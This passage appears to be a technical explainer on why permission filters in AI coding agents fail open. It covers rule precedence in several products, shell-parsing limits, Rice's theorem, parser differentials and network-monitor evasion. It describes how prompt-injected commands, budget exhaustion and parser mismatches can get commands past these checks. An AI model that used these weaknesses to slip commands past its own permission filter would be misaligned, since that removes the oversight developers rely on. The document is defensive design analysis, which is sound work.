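# Why agent permission filters fail open when inputs grow complex

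## What is an agent's permission filter, and what does it mean for it to fail open?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can act on its output by running commands, editing files or fetching web pages. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) calls that software the harness and examines the source code of eleven coding agents. All eleven had some component for safety and permissions, but these components varied enormously in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about a hundred lines, only limits cost and the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex combines written rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a running program can access, regardless of earlier decisions.

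The permission filter is the part of the harness that decides, before an action runs, whether to allow it, deny it or ask a person. In coding agents, much of its work is checking commands for the shell, the program that reads a line of command text, expands it and starts the programs it names. Shell commands are written in a small programming language and range from two words to pages of text with commands nested inside other commands. A filter has little difficulty with two-word commands, but it may be unable to finish analyzing long, nested or ambiguous ones. It still has to return an answer, which can be more permissive than the user's rules require.

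### One tool call, from proposal to shell

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the model's next step is to run the project's tests. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model can only request this, using a structured message known as a tool call. The call names a tool (here Bash, a common shell) and gives the arguments in labelled fields (here the command `npm test`, which starts a JavaScript project's test suite). The application extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back to the model, which proposes another step or finishes.

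The filter checks each call an agent requests before the call runs. Anthropic documents six steps, in a fixed order, for its coding agent, Claude Code. The first step is hooks, which are scripts that users write to inspect calls and can block a call outright. Claude Code then checks the call against the deny rules and the ask rules, in that order, even if a hook approved it. Next it applies the permission mode, a session-wide setting for how much the agent may do without asking, and then the allow rules. If the call is still undecided, it goes to a person or, when a developer has built the agent into another program, to a function that the developer supplies.

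If no rule covers tests and the session is in Manual mode, none of these checks allows or blocks `npm test`, so Claude Code prompts the developer. The prompt, as Anthropic reproduces it, shows the description "Run the test suite", the command, and a question about whether to proceed. If the developer answers with a plain yes, Claude Code passes the command text to the shell, which starts the test program, and the results go back to the model. The developer can also choose a yes that stops similar prompts. Claude Code then saves an allow rule for `npm test` followed by any text, and later sessions in that repository skip the prompt.

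The software enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code permits. But the filter judges a command's text, while the shell acts on what that text means. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) places the trust boundary of a terminal agent at the filter. In its model, everything before the filter is untrusted, and everything after it executes whatever the filter admits, with no further check. A sandbox, if one is running, restricts the effects of a command that the filter has misjudged.

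### Which rule wins

Allow rules let a matching call run without asking the user, ask rules require asking the user first, and deny rules block the call. A list of allow rules is called an allowlist, and a list of deny rules is called a denylist. A call can match several rules at once, so every product needs a way to settle conflicts.

Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides, however specific the other rules are. A deny rule that covers every command in a cloud provider's tool therefore also blocks a harmless listing command, even if a narrower allow rule covers it. Codex works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Rules* lists the possible outcomes as forbidden, prompt and allow, and Codex applies the strictest one among the matching rules.

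According to Google's *Policy engine*, Gemini CLI instead applies the matching rule with the highest priority number, whatever that rule's decision. To get this number, it divides the rule's own priority (0 to 999) by 1,000 and adds the base value of the rule's tier, which is 4 for users' rules and 5 for administrators' rules. A user's deny rule with the highest possible priority therefore scores 4.999 and loses to an administrator's allow rule with the lowest, which scores 5.000. Given the same two rules, Claude Code would deny the call. Google's scheme lets an organization write exceptions, but a deny rule holds only while no higher-numbered rule covers the same call.

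Filtering is harder when one line of text holds several commands. Claude Code splits such a line into parts and applies two tests. The line runs without a prompt only if *every* part is allowed, and a deny rule takes effect if *any* part matches it. Both tests depend on having the full list of parts. If the filter misses some, the first test is easier to pass because fewer parts have to be allowed, and a deny rule has fewer parts to match. Unless the software detects the omission and responds to it, the outcome can only stay the same or become more permissive.

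### Failing open and failing closed

From strictest to most permissive, the three outcomes are deny, ask, and allow. The policy is the outcome that the user's rules would give if the filter applied them to what the shell will actually run. A permission filter *fails open* when it returns a more permissive outcome than the policy, either because it could not complete a check or because the check gave a wrong answer. Asking about an action that the policy denies therefore counts as failing open. A filter *fails closed* when it refuses an action because it could not complete the check. *Escalation* means passing the action to a person or another judge instead of allowing it automatically.

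MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open more narrowly. Its entry covers a product that, by design, responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than it could have chosen, such as the most permissive access settings. MITRE attributes this design to a wish to "fail functional" and keep down administration and support costs. The definition leaves out a filter that misinterprets a command and approves it without registering an error, a case that matters just as much for permission filters.

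Incomplete rules are a separate problem. If a denylist omits a dangerous program, a filter that lets the program run has applied the list correctly, even though the list doesn't do what its author intended. Chen and Lin study that gap between list and intent, and deliberately exclude defects in the filtering software. Those defects deserve separate attention because they can let a dangerous program run even when the list is complete.

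By this definition, a filter can fail open even when it asks the developer for approval. Claude Code normally runs read-only commands without asking, but it does ask if it can parse a command only in part or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters, the most its analysis can handle. For a long but harmless command, the outcome changes from allow to ask, which briefly delays the developer. Another filter with the same fallback might ask before it finds the part of a long command that a deny rule forbids. It would then have turned a deny into an ask, and so failed open. Whether asking is the cautious choice depends on what the rules required, which the filter did not determine.

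Codex has the same problem in another form. It splits a script into separate commands only when the script is a plain chain of them, and applies its rules to anything more elaborate as a single unit. An allow rule for one program then can't approve the rest of the script, which is the conservative behavior OpenAI wants. But a rule forbidding one program also no longer has a separate command to match, so the approval policy and the sandbox must be relied on instead.

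### What an "ask" turns into

A prompt can be a failure even though a person can still refuse, because the protection it gives depends on how carefully that person reads it. It is a real check when an attentive developer reads each command before it runs, but it is close to an allow when the developer has been clicking through prompts all afternoon. Chen and Lin cite an approval rate of 93% and conclude that the list of things to ask about largely collapses into an allowlist.

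When nobody is there to answer, an "ask" result usually becomes a denial. Claude Code's non-interactive runs start in Manual mode by default, and the software denies any call in those runs that needs approval, unless a rule, a hook or the developer's own code approves it. A stricter setting, dontAsk, converts prompts into denials. Gemini CLI also treats "ask" as "deny" when it runs non-interactively. Qoder, which makes another coding agent, explains in its documentation that if the result is still "ask" after all the rules have been checked, the runtime environment determines what happens.

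Increasingly, a second model decides whether an action may run. Claude Code's auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, sends a classifier many actions that would otherwise have prompted the user, although a user's explicit ask rules still produce a prompt. Codex offers an optional reviewer of the same kind. Both vendors chose to block the action when the second model fails. Claude Code denies an action when the classifier returns no verdict. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex treats a reviewer response it cannot parse as a refusal, and it does not run the action if the review times out.

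In one narrow case, Claude Code also treats the lack of a human response as a denial. If a terminal prompt in auto mode about deleting a critical directory, such as the user's home directory, goes unanswered for two minutes, Claude Code denies the command. After three unanswered prompts in a session, it stops showing them and denies such deletions immediately.

So when a filter asks about an action it should have denied, the mistake does no damage in an unattended run that refuses every prompt, may do none if a careful person reads the prompt, and amounts to permission if the reader is tired. It counts as failing open in all three cases because a deny rule is meant to block the action without leaving the decision to whoever or whatever answers the prompt.

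### Two principles from 1975

Computer scientists worked out most of this reasoning long before agents existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to stored information, and two of them apply directly to permission filters.

The first is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system starts from no access and identifies the conditions that justify granting it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, favor it because its mistakes are easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, and they complain, so someone finds the fault quickly. A faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to admit those it should have stopped, and in normal use nobody may notice.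 Claude Code's rules can fail in both ways. When an allow rule fails to match, the developer sees an unexpected prompt and can fix the rule. When a deny rule fails to match, the command may run without a prompt, or the developer may see a prompt that looks like any other.

The other principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone may have changed the permissions since. A saved "don't ask again" is roughly this kind of remembered result, and it covers a family of commands even though the developer saw only one of them.

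A filter that reads command text falls short of this principle because it checks the command that starts a program but not the files the program then opens. Anthropic acknowledges this gap in Claude Code. Rules that deny access to a file cover Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognizes, but not a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic points users to the sandbox for that case. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely but does not prove it broken.

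### Three routes to an unintended permission

Agents read web pages, bug reports and other people's code, any of which can contain instructions that influence the commands the model proposes. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Chen and Lin therefore assume an adversary who can dictate the proposed commands and who knows the filter's rules, since projects often store those rules alongside their code. Handling ordinary commands well does little to protect against this adversary, who can choose whichever form of command the filter handles worst.

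A filter can fail when it cannot determine what a command means, for example because the command refers to a value that exists only once the shell runs. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks a forced, recursive delete if the target is a variable that nothing in the visible conversation has set, because it cannot tell what the command would remove.

A filter can also misread a command because the shell interprets the same text differently. Anthropic built a specific warning into Claude Code for cases where such a mismatch could leave a dangerous deletion unchecked. A general allow rule for shell commands is not enough to approve a command that triggers this warning.

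The remaining route is exhaustion of the checking budget. Each filter has such a budget, which limits the time it spends on a command or the size, depth or number of parts it examines. The budget may count characters, as Claude Code's limit of 10,000 does, or commands, as one coding agent's limit of fifty did. Any finite budget leaves some commands partly unread, and the filter still has to return an outcome for them.

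## Can a filter know what a shell command will do before it runs?

A filter can predict what some shell commands will do, but no filter can do this for every command. The shell's language is powerful enough that no algorithm can answer certain questions for all commands. A command's effect also depends on files and settings that the filter may not have access to. Neither problem forces a filter to fail open, because it can refuse any command it cannot analyze.

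### Input as a formal language

Research in language-theoretic security, or LangSec, traces many security flaws to how software reads its input. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue that an attacker's input is in effect a program, because it makes the receiving software perform computations its designers never intended. They propose defining exactly which inputs are valid and rejecting all others before the software acts on them.

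In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, and a string is a finite sequence of symbols. All correctly written dates form a language, and so do all valid shell scripts. A recognizer determines whether a string belongs to a language. A parser also returns the string's structure, so every parser is a recognizer too.

A parser is sound if it accepts only strings in its language, and complete if it accepts all of them. It terminates if it eventually stops on every string. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) uses these properties to judge software that reads network messages, but they apply equally well to a permission filter. An unsound filter fails open because it approves commands outside the permitted set. An incomplete filter refuses some permitted commands, which hinders work but doesn't reduce safety. In the extreme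 case, a filter that refuses every command is sound but useless.

Some languages require a more complex recognizer than others. The linguist Noam Chomsky grouped languages into a hierarchy of classes, shown here from simplest to most complex. Each class contains all the classes in the rows above it.

| Class of language | Machine that can recognize it | Working memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
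| Regular | Finite automaton | A fixed number of states | Fixed-length network packets |
| Deterministic context-free | Pushdown automaton with one possible move at each step | A stack, which adds and removes items only at one end | Nested data formats such as JSON |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton with a choice of moves | A stack | Text that reads the same backwards |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | Space in proportion to the input | Formats in which one field gives the length of another |
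| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | Unlimited | Programs that eventually finish |

Each new class includes languages that no machine from the rows above can recognize. For a language in the last row, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, accepts every string in the language but may run forever on a string outside it. A problem is undecidable if no machine can always finish with the right answer.

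LangSec bases its advice on this hierarchy. It advises designers to describe the valid input with a grammar, a set of rules that generates the language, and to use a recognizer powerful enough for that language, because a weaker one will misjudge some strings. The recognizer should examine the whole input before any other code acts on it. The language should be no more powerful than the job requires, so a format that doesn't need nesting shouldn't allow it. Sassaman and colleagues treat computational power as a privilege, which a system should grant as sparingly as access to files. The project's home page, *Language-theoretic Security*, calls this approach the only path to trustworthy software that takes untrusted input.

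A permission filter has to find the commands in a line of text and then judge what they will do. These are separate problems, because a language's power to compute doesn't make its grammar hard to check. A Python interpreter can quickly tell whether a file is valid Python, although no tool can tell in every case whether the program will ever finish. Sassaman and colleagues blur this distinction in their 2011 argument when they conclude that recognizing valid SQL, the standard language for database queries, is undecidable because recursive queries let it express any computation. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, treats excessive power in what inputs can express as related to complicated syntax but distinct from it.

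### Checks scattered through the code

*The Seven Turrets of Babel* catalogues seven recurring mistakes in handling input. One is shotgun parsing, in which programmers mix their checks into the code that processes the input, instead of completing the checks first, and hope that together they catch every bad case. A late check may also find the input invalid after the program has acted on the earlier part, which can leave the program in a state that nobody planned for.

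Momot and colleagues read the reports of 47 security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, from January 2015 to June 2016. They judged that a design free of the mistakes in the catalogue would have prevented 35 of them. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input or failing to reject it. LangSec would not have prevented the other 12, which were generally errors in cryptography or in coordinating simultaneous operations. They blamed none of the 47 on an input language too high in the Chomsky hierarchy, so in OpenSSL, at least, failing to check input fully before using it caused more flaws than the theoretical class of the language. These are estimates by advocates of LangSec, who decided case by case what a different design would have prevented.

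A permission filter can suffer from shotgun parsing even though it runs before the shell does anything. It may be a collection of separate tests for deletions, redirected output and nested commands. If each test interprets the raw text in its own way, no part of the filter determines what the whole command is. A filter that followed LangSec's advice would parse the command once, reject it if parsing failed, and apply every rule to the resulting structure.

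### Counting brackets with a fixed memory

The language of balanced round brackets shows why a recognizer that is too weak must make mistakes. In this language, every opening bracket has a matching closing one, so `(())` belongs to it and `(()` does not.

The simplest kind of recognizer is a finite automaton. It reads its input from left to right, moving between a fixed number of states, and has no memory beyond its current state (Moore, 2019, *Automata, languages, and grammars*). In a checker for balanced brackets, each state can represent the number of brackets currently open. Suppose the checker has states for depths 0 to 3, plus a "reject" state. It starts at 0, moves up one on each opening bracket and down one on each closing bracket, and accepts the string if it finishes at 0. A closing bracket at depth 0 sends it to "reject" permanently. The checker is always right if the nesting goes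 no deeper than 3.

The checker has no state for a fourth opening bracket, so the designer must decide where that bracket leads. If the checker stays at 3, it fails open. Four opening brackets followed by three closing ones take it through 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and it accepts a string with one bracket still open. It also rejects four opening brackets followed by four closing ones, which is balanced. If the fourth opening bracket leads to "reject" instead, the checker fails closed, refusing some balanced strings but never accepting an unbalanced one. Both designs use the same amount of memory.

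Adding states raises the limit but cannot remove it. There are n + 1 strings made of zero to n opening brackets, so a checker with n states must end in the same state for at least two of them, say those with i and j brackets. Adding i closing brackets to each balances the first string but not the second, yet the checker gives the same answer for both.

Real command text has several kinds of brackets and quotation marks, and a checker has to track which are open and in what order. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes an automaton with one state for every possible sequence of open brackets. For k kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of m, it needs 1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ states. With two kinds, a depth of 3 takes 15 states, a depth of 10 takes 2,047, and a depth of 20 takes more than two million.

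A program with a stack avoids this explosion. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it when the matching one arrives, so the same few rules work at any depth. The stack still grows with the nesting, and Hewitt and colleagues prove that no one-pass method can use substantially less memory, because any such method must distinguish all kᵐ sequences of m open brackets of k types. Since real computers have finite memory, every such checker must stop at some depth. A stack can put that depth far beyond the nesting in ordinary commands, but the designer still has to choose what the checker does when it reaches the limit.

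In the strict sense, a regular expression is a text-search pattern built from fixed text, choice and repetition, and it can describe exactly the languages that finite automata recognize. Many modern tools add features that go further, so a pattern called a regular expression may be more powerful than this. A rule that allows a command name followed by any text is regular in the strict sense. It can check how a line begins, but it can't follow arbitrarily deep nesting to find where one command ends and the next begins.

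This weakness has appeared in defenses against SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary user input. Several research groups tried to stop these attacks by approximating an application's legitimate queries with a finite automaton. One group conceded that its approximation accepted too much, but reported that the nested constructions that would make this matter did not turn up in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found four such constructions in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a popular database, including balanced parentheses. PostgreSQL therefore accepts queries the automaton cannot track, but this finding does not establish how often applications produce them.

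### How the shell turns text into actions

A shell is harder to analyze than a bracket language because it rewrites each command before running it. In *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, Greenberg and Blatt (2019) built Smoosh, a mathematical model of the POSIX shell standard, which Bash and similar shells largely follow. Smoosh is also a working shell, so they could test it against seven existing ones.

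Most programming languages evaluate the parts of an expression and combine the results. The shell treats the parts as text and expands them, in four stages:

1. It replaces special codes. A tilde becomes a home directory, a variable's name becomes its value, an arithmetic expression becomes a number, and a command written inside another command becomes the inner command's output.
2. It splits the results into separate arguments, usually at spaces.
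3. It replaces file-name patterns with the names of matching files.
4. It removes the quotation marks that controlled the earlier stages.

If a command contains an unquoted variable, a filter that doesn't know the variable's value can't tell how many arguments the command will have. For example, if a command lists whatever file a variable names and the value is `a b`, the shell lists two files, a and b. With quotation marks around the variable, it looks for one file whose name contains a space. A pattern such as `a*` matches every file name starting with "a", so its result depends on which files are present when the shell expands it. Greenberg and Blatt model this as a search during execution, which a parser can't carry out on the text alone. Mistakes about expansion can do damage even without an attacker, and Greenberg and Blatt cite one in a script for Steam, a computer-games platform,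 that wiped hard drives.

Command substitution inserts an inner command's output into an outer command. The shell must expand and run the inner command before it can finish expanding the outer one. A filter could therefore get the outer command's final text only by running the inner command, which it was supposed to check first.

Even a command's name doesn't always show which code will run, because an earlier command may have changed the shell's state. That state includes variables, functions, the current directory, many options, and aliases, which are short names that stand for longer text. The POSIX standard has a two-step, eleven-point procedure for deciding whether a name refers to a command built into the shell, a function defined earlier, or a program on disk.

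Smoosh has a symbolic mode that simulates the operating system and lets a user step through each expansion without touching real files. A tool like this can predict what a command will do to the extent that someone can supply the state the shell will have. A permission filter rarely has all of that state, and another program can change a file between the check and the run.

### Finding the words without running the script

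Aliases cause trouble even earlier, when the shell splits text into words. In *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2017) set out to parse the scripts that Debian, a version of Linux, runs when it installs or removes software. They found that a finite automaton cannot reliably split these scripts into words, because a word can contain nested quotations.

A parser can handle nesting with a stack, but a stack doesn't help with aliases, which the shell substitutes just before it parses the text. A script can define an alias one way if some program succeeds and another way if it fails, so whether a later `for` begins a loop or is merely an argument can depend on that program's result. Since the program could be anything, no parser can always tell which it is without running the program. The built-in command `eval` assembles text while the script runs and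 then executes it, so the final command may not exist when a filter reads the script.

Such constructions were rare in practice. The parser handled 31,484 of the 31,521 POSIX shell scripts, or 99.88%, at an average of 12 milliseconds each. Only two scripts used aliases, both outside any control structure, and 30 used `eval`. Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen (2018) later presented the parser as *Morbig*. It avoids the undecidable case by restricting the language. According to its Debian manual page, it carries out alias definitions only at the top level of a script, not inside a conditional. Oils (2019), a project that develops a new shell, similarly reports that parsing Bash is undecidable in general, but that a parser can handle almost all of it without running anything.

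These results are less reassuring for someone designing a permission filter than for a Debian maintainer, because people wrote the Debian scripts in good faith, whereas an attacker can choose the rare construction every time. Parsing a script also doesn't show what values its words will expand to when it runs. Of the scripts' 3,564 `for` loops, 1,147 ran over values that included variables and 213 over values that included another command's output. Jeannerod and colleagues could work out the full list of values in advance for at least 59% of the loops, leaving up to 41% where they could not. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue that tools could analyze shell programs much more thoroughly before they run, but observe that current practice still relies on surface-level syntax checks.

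### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even with a flawless parser and a complete copy of every file and variable, a filter could not be perfect, because of Rice's theorem. In the 1950s, Rice proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior, as opposed to its text, has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

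No filter can always tell whether a script will delete a particular file. Such a filter would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer that question in every case. A script could run any program that only calculates and never touches files, and then delete the file. It would delete the file exactly when the calculation finishes, so the filter's answer would reveal whether the calculation ever ends. This limit applies to shell scripts because they have loops and variables and can start programs written in any other language.

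The theorem still allows a filter to search any command for a forbidden word, because that is a property of the text, and to give correct answers about many particular scripts. Momot and colleagues add that the halting problem is decidable in principle on real computers, because their memory is finite, though the analysis is very difficult and often impractical.

Limiting how much a program may compute doesn't make its behavior easy to predict, either. Momot and colleagues cite Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose contracts are programs written in a fully general language. Ethereum charged a fee for each operation but didn't limit how complex a contract's meaning could be. In 2016, thieves exploited behavior the designers hadn't anticipated to take a large sum from The DAO, an investment fund built on such a contract.

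For everyday commands, missing information is a more common obstacle than undecidability. Any filter can parse `npm test`, which has two words, no nesting and no loop. But the command runs whatever the project's configuration file defines as the tests, so a developer who approves it also approves the contents of a file that the agent may be able to edit.

### A safe filter that is not perfect

Rice's theorem rules out a filter that approves every safe command and refuses every unsafe one. A filter can still be sound but incomplete, meaning that it refuses every unsafe command but also some safe ones. To build one, the designer chooses a set of commands simple enough to analyze completely. The filter approves a command if it is in that set and the rules permit it, and refuses everything else.

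Rice's theorem also implies that a filter that approves only safe commands must refuse infinitely many other safe ones. If it refused only a finite number, the designer could add them to a list of approved commands and obtain the perfect filter that the theorem rules out. Better analysis can let the filter approve more safe commands, but never all of them. How much this matters in practice depends on whether people need the ones it still refuses.

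Sassaman and colleagues recommend this approach for SQL and describe Dejector, a 2005 tool that starts with an application's known-good queries and reduces the database's grammar to the rules needed to produce them. A parser built from the reduced grammar rejects any query with a different structure. Dejector takes its grammar directly from PostgreSQL, so the filter and the database parse queries the same way, but each version of the tool works with only one version of the database's parser.

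Shell commands are a harder case because a coding agent is useful largely for writing commands that nobody listed in advance, whereas a web application usually sends a limited set of queries. Even a shell command with simple syntax can be unpredictable. Greenberg and Blatt's model implies that the filter must be able to compute every expansion in a command, or reject any command that contains one. It must also establish that each name refers to the expected program. Even then, someone has to know what that program does with its arguments.

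The filter must also identify simple commands the same way the shell does. *ParseGap* (2026) documents coding agents whose checkers split command text differently from Bash, so a line the filter treats as simple may not be simple in Bash.

Sassaman and colleagues doubt that a separate monitor can solve the problem. They argue that a monitor that reproduces the computations of the system it protects exchanges one undecidable problem for another, because its designers must then show that the monitor and the system behave alike, rather than judge the input. This is a serious objection to a filter that tries to imitate all of Bash. It is weaker against a filter that accepts only a small subset, because the filter and Bash then need to agree on much less. Codex takes a step in this direction by splitting only plain chains of commands, although it doesn't automatically refuse the rest.

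### Restricted shells

An older design puts the restrictions inside the shell. Bash has a restricted mode called rbash. According to GNU's Bash manual, rbash users cannot change directory, alter the variable that sets where the shell looks for programs, replace the shell with another program, or re-enable built-in commands that an administrator has disabled.

Restricted mode avoids two of the main problems of an external filter. The same program parses the command and enforces the restrictions, so the command's structure can't be interpreted one way when it is checked and another when it is run. That program also has access to the actual variables, aliases and files when the command runs.

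GNU describes Bash's restricted mode, rbash, as only one component of a useful restricted environment. When a user runs a shell script, rbash turns off the restrictions in the new shell that executes it. Some ordinary programs also let a user start a shell from inside them. GNU therefore advises administrators to offer only a few verified programs, place users in a directory where they cannot write files, keep the restricted shell from executing scripts, and remove settings that change how programs behave.

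All of this advice concerns what can happen after the shell has read a command correctly. Once an approved program starts, it runs with the user's permissions and doesn't have to go back through the restricted shell. For modern systems, GNU describes jails, zones and containers as more secure. These are sandboxes, so they don't depend on predicting what a program will do.

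## Why do a filter and the program behind it read the same input differently?

A restricted shell checks a command with the same parser it uses to run it. Most filters are separate programs with their own parsers, so the filter and the program behind it can interpret the same input differently. Sometimes one parser has a bug. Often the standard for the input leaves some cases undefined, or the input violates the standard and each parser handles it differently. The correct interpretation may also depend on information that only one of the programs has. Researchers in network security have studied such disagreements since the 1990s, and most of their findings apply to command filters.

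### One string, two structures

*A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, formally defines a parser differential as a case where two parsers accept the same valid string but build different parse trees from it. For example, two parsers might both read `8 - 3 - 2` without reporting an error. If one groups from the left, it builds (8 − 3) − 2, which equals 3. If the other groups from the right, it builds 8 − (3 − 2), which equals 7.

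A permission filter and the shell each build their own structure from the command text. The filter applies the user's rules to its structure, but the shell runs the one it built itself. If the rules give the same outcome for both structures, the difference between them does no harm. If the rules would give a stricter outcome for the shell's structure, the filter has failed open. If they would give a more lenient outcome, the filter blocks or questions a command that the policy allows.

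### Proving that two parsers agree

A vendor would like to prove that the filter and the program never read a string differently. If each parser follows a written grammar, this means comparing the two grammars. But no algorithm can determine, for every pair of context-free grammars, even whether they generate the same strings.

The standard proof turns the halting problem into a question about grammars. Imagine writing out a program's complete run as a text that records the state of its memory after each step. A text fails to be a correct record if it contains at least one error: it starts in the wrong state, it doesn't end with the program stopping, or one of its steps doesn't follow from the step before. A context-free grammar can generate every text that contains an error. Exposing an error takes only one comparison between neighboring steps, and a machine with a stack and a choice of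 moves can guess where to make it. (Writing every second step backwards lets the stack do the comparing.)

If the program never stops, no correct record exists, so this grammar generates every possible text. If the program stops, the grammar leaves out the correct record. An algorithm that could tell whether this grammar is equivalent to one that generates every text could therefore tell whether the program stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for every program.

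The proof relies on guessing, which is impossible in deterministic context-free languages because their recognizers have only one possible move at each step. Mathematicians showed in the 1990s that an algorithm can determine whether two such languages are the same. Momot and colleagues advise designers to keep input languages within this class mainly for that reason, although they concede that developers could hardly use the algorithm on real parsers.

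Ali and Smith point out that comparing sets of strings is the wrong test, since the two subtraction parsers accept exactly the same strings and still disagree. The test should be whether two grammars generate the same strings *with the same trees*. This question is stricter but easier to answer, and it has been known since 1968 that an algorithm can decide it for all context-free grammars. The method adds a pair of brackets around whatever each grammar rule produces, so that every string shows its own tree. Grammars with these brackets are deterministic, so the existing algorithm for deterministic grammars can compare them.

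Few vendors can use this, because real parsers seldom follow a written grammar. Ali and Smith found one that worked by searching its input for a keyword with grep, a text-search tool. Bash is harder still, because parsing it is undecidable in general. Researchers therefore mostly look for differentials by fuzzing, which means generating many unusual inputs, giving them to both programs and comparing the results. Fuzzing finds many differentials but can't show that none remain.

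### What the simple definition leaves out

Ali and Smith traced eighteen known cases to their causes and found that many did not fit the simple definition.

In some cases, the input was invalid and both parsers should have rejected it. Apple's iOS had several parsers for XML, a common data format, and in 2020 a researcher showed that they disagreed about a malformed comment. One parser treated it as the start of a comment and ignored the text that followed, while another treated the comment as already closed and acted on that text. The disagreement was useful to attackers because iOS uses XML to represent apps' permissions.

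In other cases, the two programs built the same parse tree but interpreted it differently, so comparing the trees would not have revealed the mismatch. GitLab, a service for hosting code, had a front server that rewrote certain types of request before passing them on. The server behind it applied an optional header that changes a request's type, but the front server ignored that header, so the two could treat the same request as different types.

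A standard can also permit two readings. The standard for JSON, another data format, recommends that each name in an object appear only once, but it doesn't forbid repeats, and it requires parsers to accept everything that conforms. If a name appears twice with different values, one parser may keep the first value and another the last, and both comply with the standard.

Ali and Smith count people as readers too. In 2022, HP reported a malicious PDF with an attached file whose name looked like part of the PDF reader's own warning, so the prompt seemed to state that the file had been verified. A developer answering a permission prompt is in the same position, because an attacker may have influenced some of its text.

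### A monitor that could only watch

Network intrusion detection systems search for attacks in copies of the packets (small units of data) that travel over a network. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, observed that such a monitor must predict how a different machine will treat each packet, and that it can be wrong in two ways. In what they call insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the target machine discards. An attacker can use such packets to break up a suspicious word so that the monitor doesn't find it. In evasion, the target accepts a packet that the monitor discards, so the monitor misses its contents.

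Making a monitor stricter reduces insertion, in which the monitor accepts packets that the target rejects, but makes evasion easier, in which the target accepts packets that the monitor rejects. To prevent both, the monitor must process packets exactly as the target does, and targets differed in how they processed them. For example, fragments of a packet can overlap and contain different data. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, whereas Linux kept the newer data in some overlaps. A monitor with one fixed rule would therefore misread the traffic to some of the machines it protected. Even a monitor with a record of every machine's operating system couldn't detect whether a target had run out of memory and dropped a packet.

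Ptacek and Newsham call a problem ambiguous if the monitor needs a second source of information to solve it. A shell command with an unquoted variable is ambiguous because the filter also needs the variable's value to interpret it.

The researchers tested four popular products with a well-known attack on web servers, using 27 tests that each sent the attack in a slightly different way. All four products detected it in the two tests that sent it plainly. None detected it in any of the fragmentation tests that the researchers could run on that product. One product could reassemble fragments, but its search for attacks didn't work on data that arrived in fragments.

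Some problems were easy to fix, for example by verifying checksums to detect damaged packets. Others had no obvious solution as long as the monitor relied only on network traffic. At best, it could warn that the traffic looked abnormal, without identifying the attack.

### Rewriting the input so that one reading remains

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed changing the traffic instead of trying to better predict how target machines will read it. Their normalizer sits on the path into a site, ahead of both the monitor and the target machines. It reassembles fragments, resolves any conflict between overlapping pieces and forwards a clean packet, so it no longer matters which rule each machine would have applied to the overlap. Handley and his colleagues went through the packet headers field by field and found more than 70 corrections of this kind.

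They also considered other ways to handle ambiguity. Running the detection software on every machine would work, but a site would lose the convenience of watching all its traffic from a few points. A database of how each machine behaves would require a model of every version of every operating system and application in use. The monitor could also follow each possible interpretation separately, but this is practical only when there are few. In one of their examples, eight packets contain two candidates for each of four letters, which makes 16 possible texts, and each further ambiguity of this kind doubles the number.

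Normalization can damage legitimate traffic. Each packet carries a counter that limits how many more times the network will forward it, and a packet with a low count may reach the monitor but never the target. Raising low counts removes this ambiguity but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on them. Handley and colleagues sometimes chose a more lenient response to avoid breaking connections. The standard requires one reserved bit in the header to be zero. If a packet arrives with that bit set, they recommend clearing it and forwarding the packet, so that connections keep working if a later standard gives the bit a use.

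When a passive monitor is overwhelmed, traffic continues without inspection, so the monitor fails open whatever its designers intended. A normalizer also has the advantage of being on the path, where it can stop traffic it can't process, although an attacker may then be able to make it cut off legitimate connections. A permission filter is on the path too, so it can refuse a command it can't read. But Handley and colleagues describe one ambiguity that a normalizer can't remove. It occurs in TCP, the protocol that keeps a stream of packets in order.

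### Certificates, app packages and web requests

A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. The site's owner requests one from a certificate authority, which checks that the applicant controls the named site before signing the certificate. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) showed that the authority and the browser could read the same name differently. An attacker could therefore prove control of an obscure site and receive a certificate that browsers would accept for a bank.

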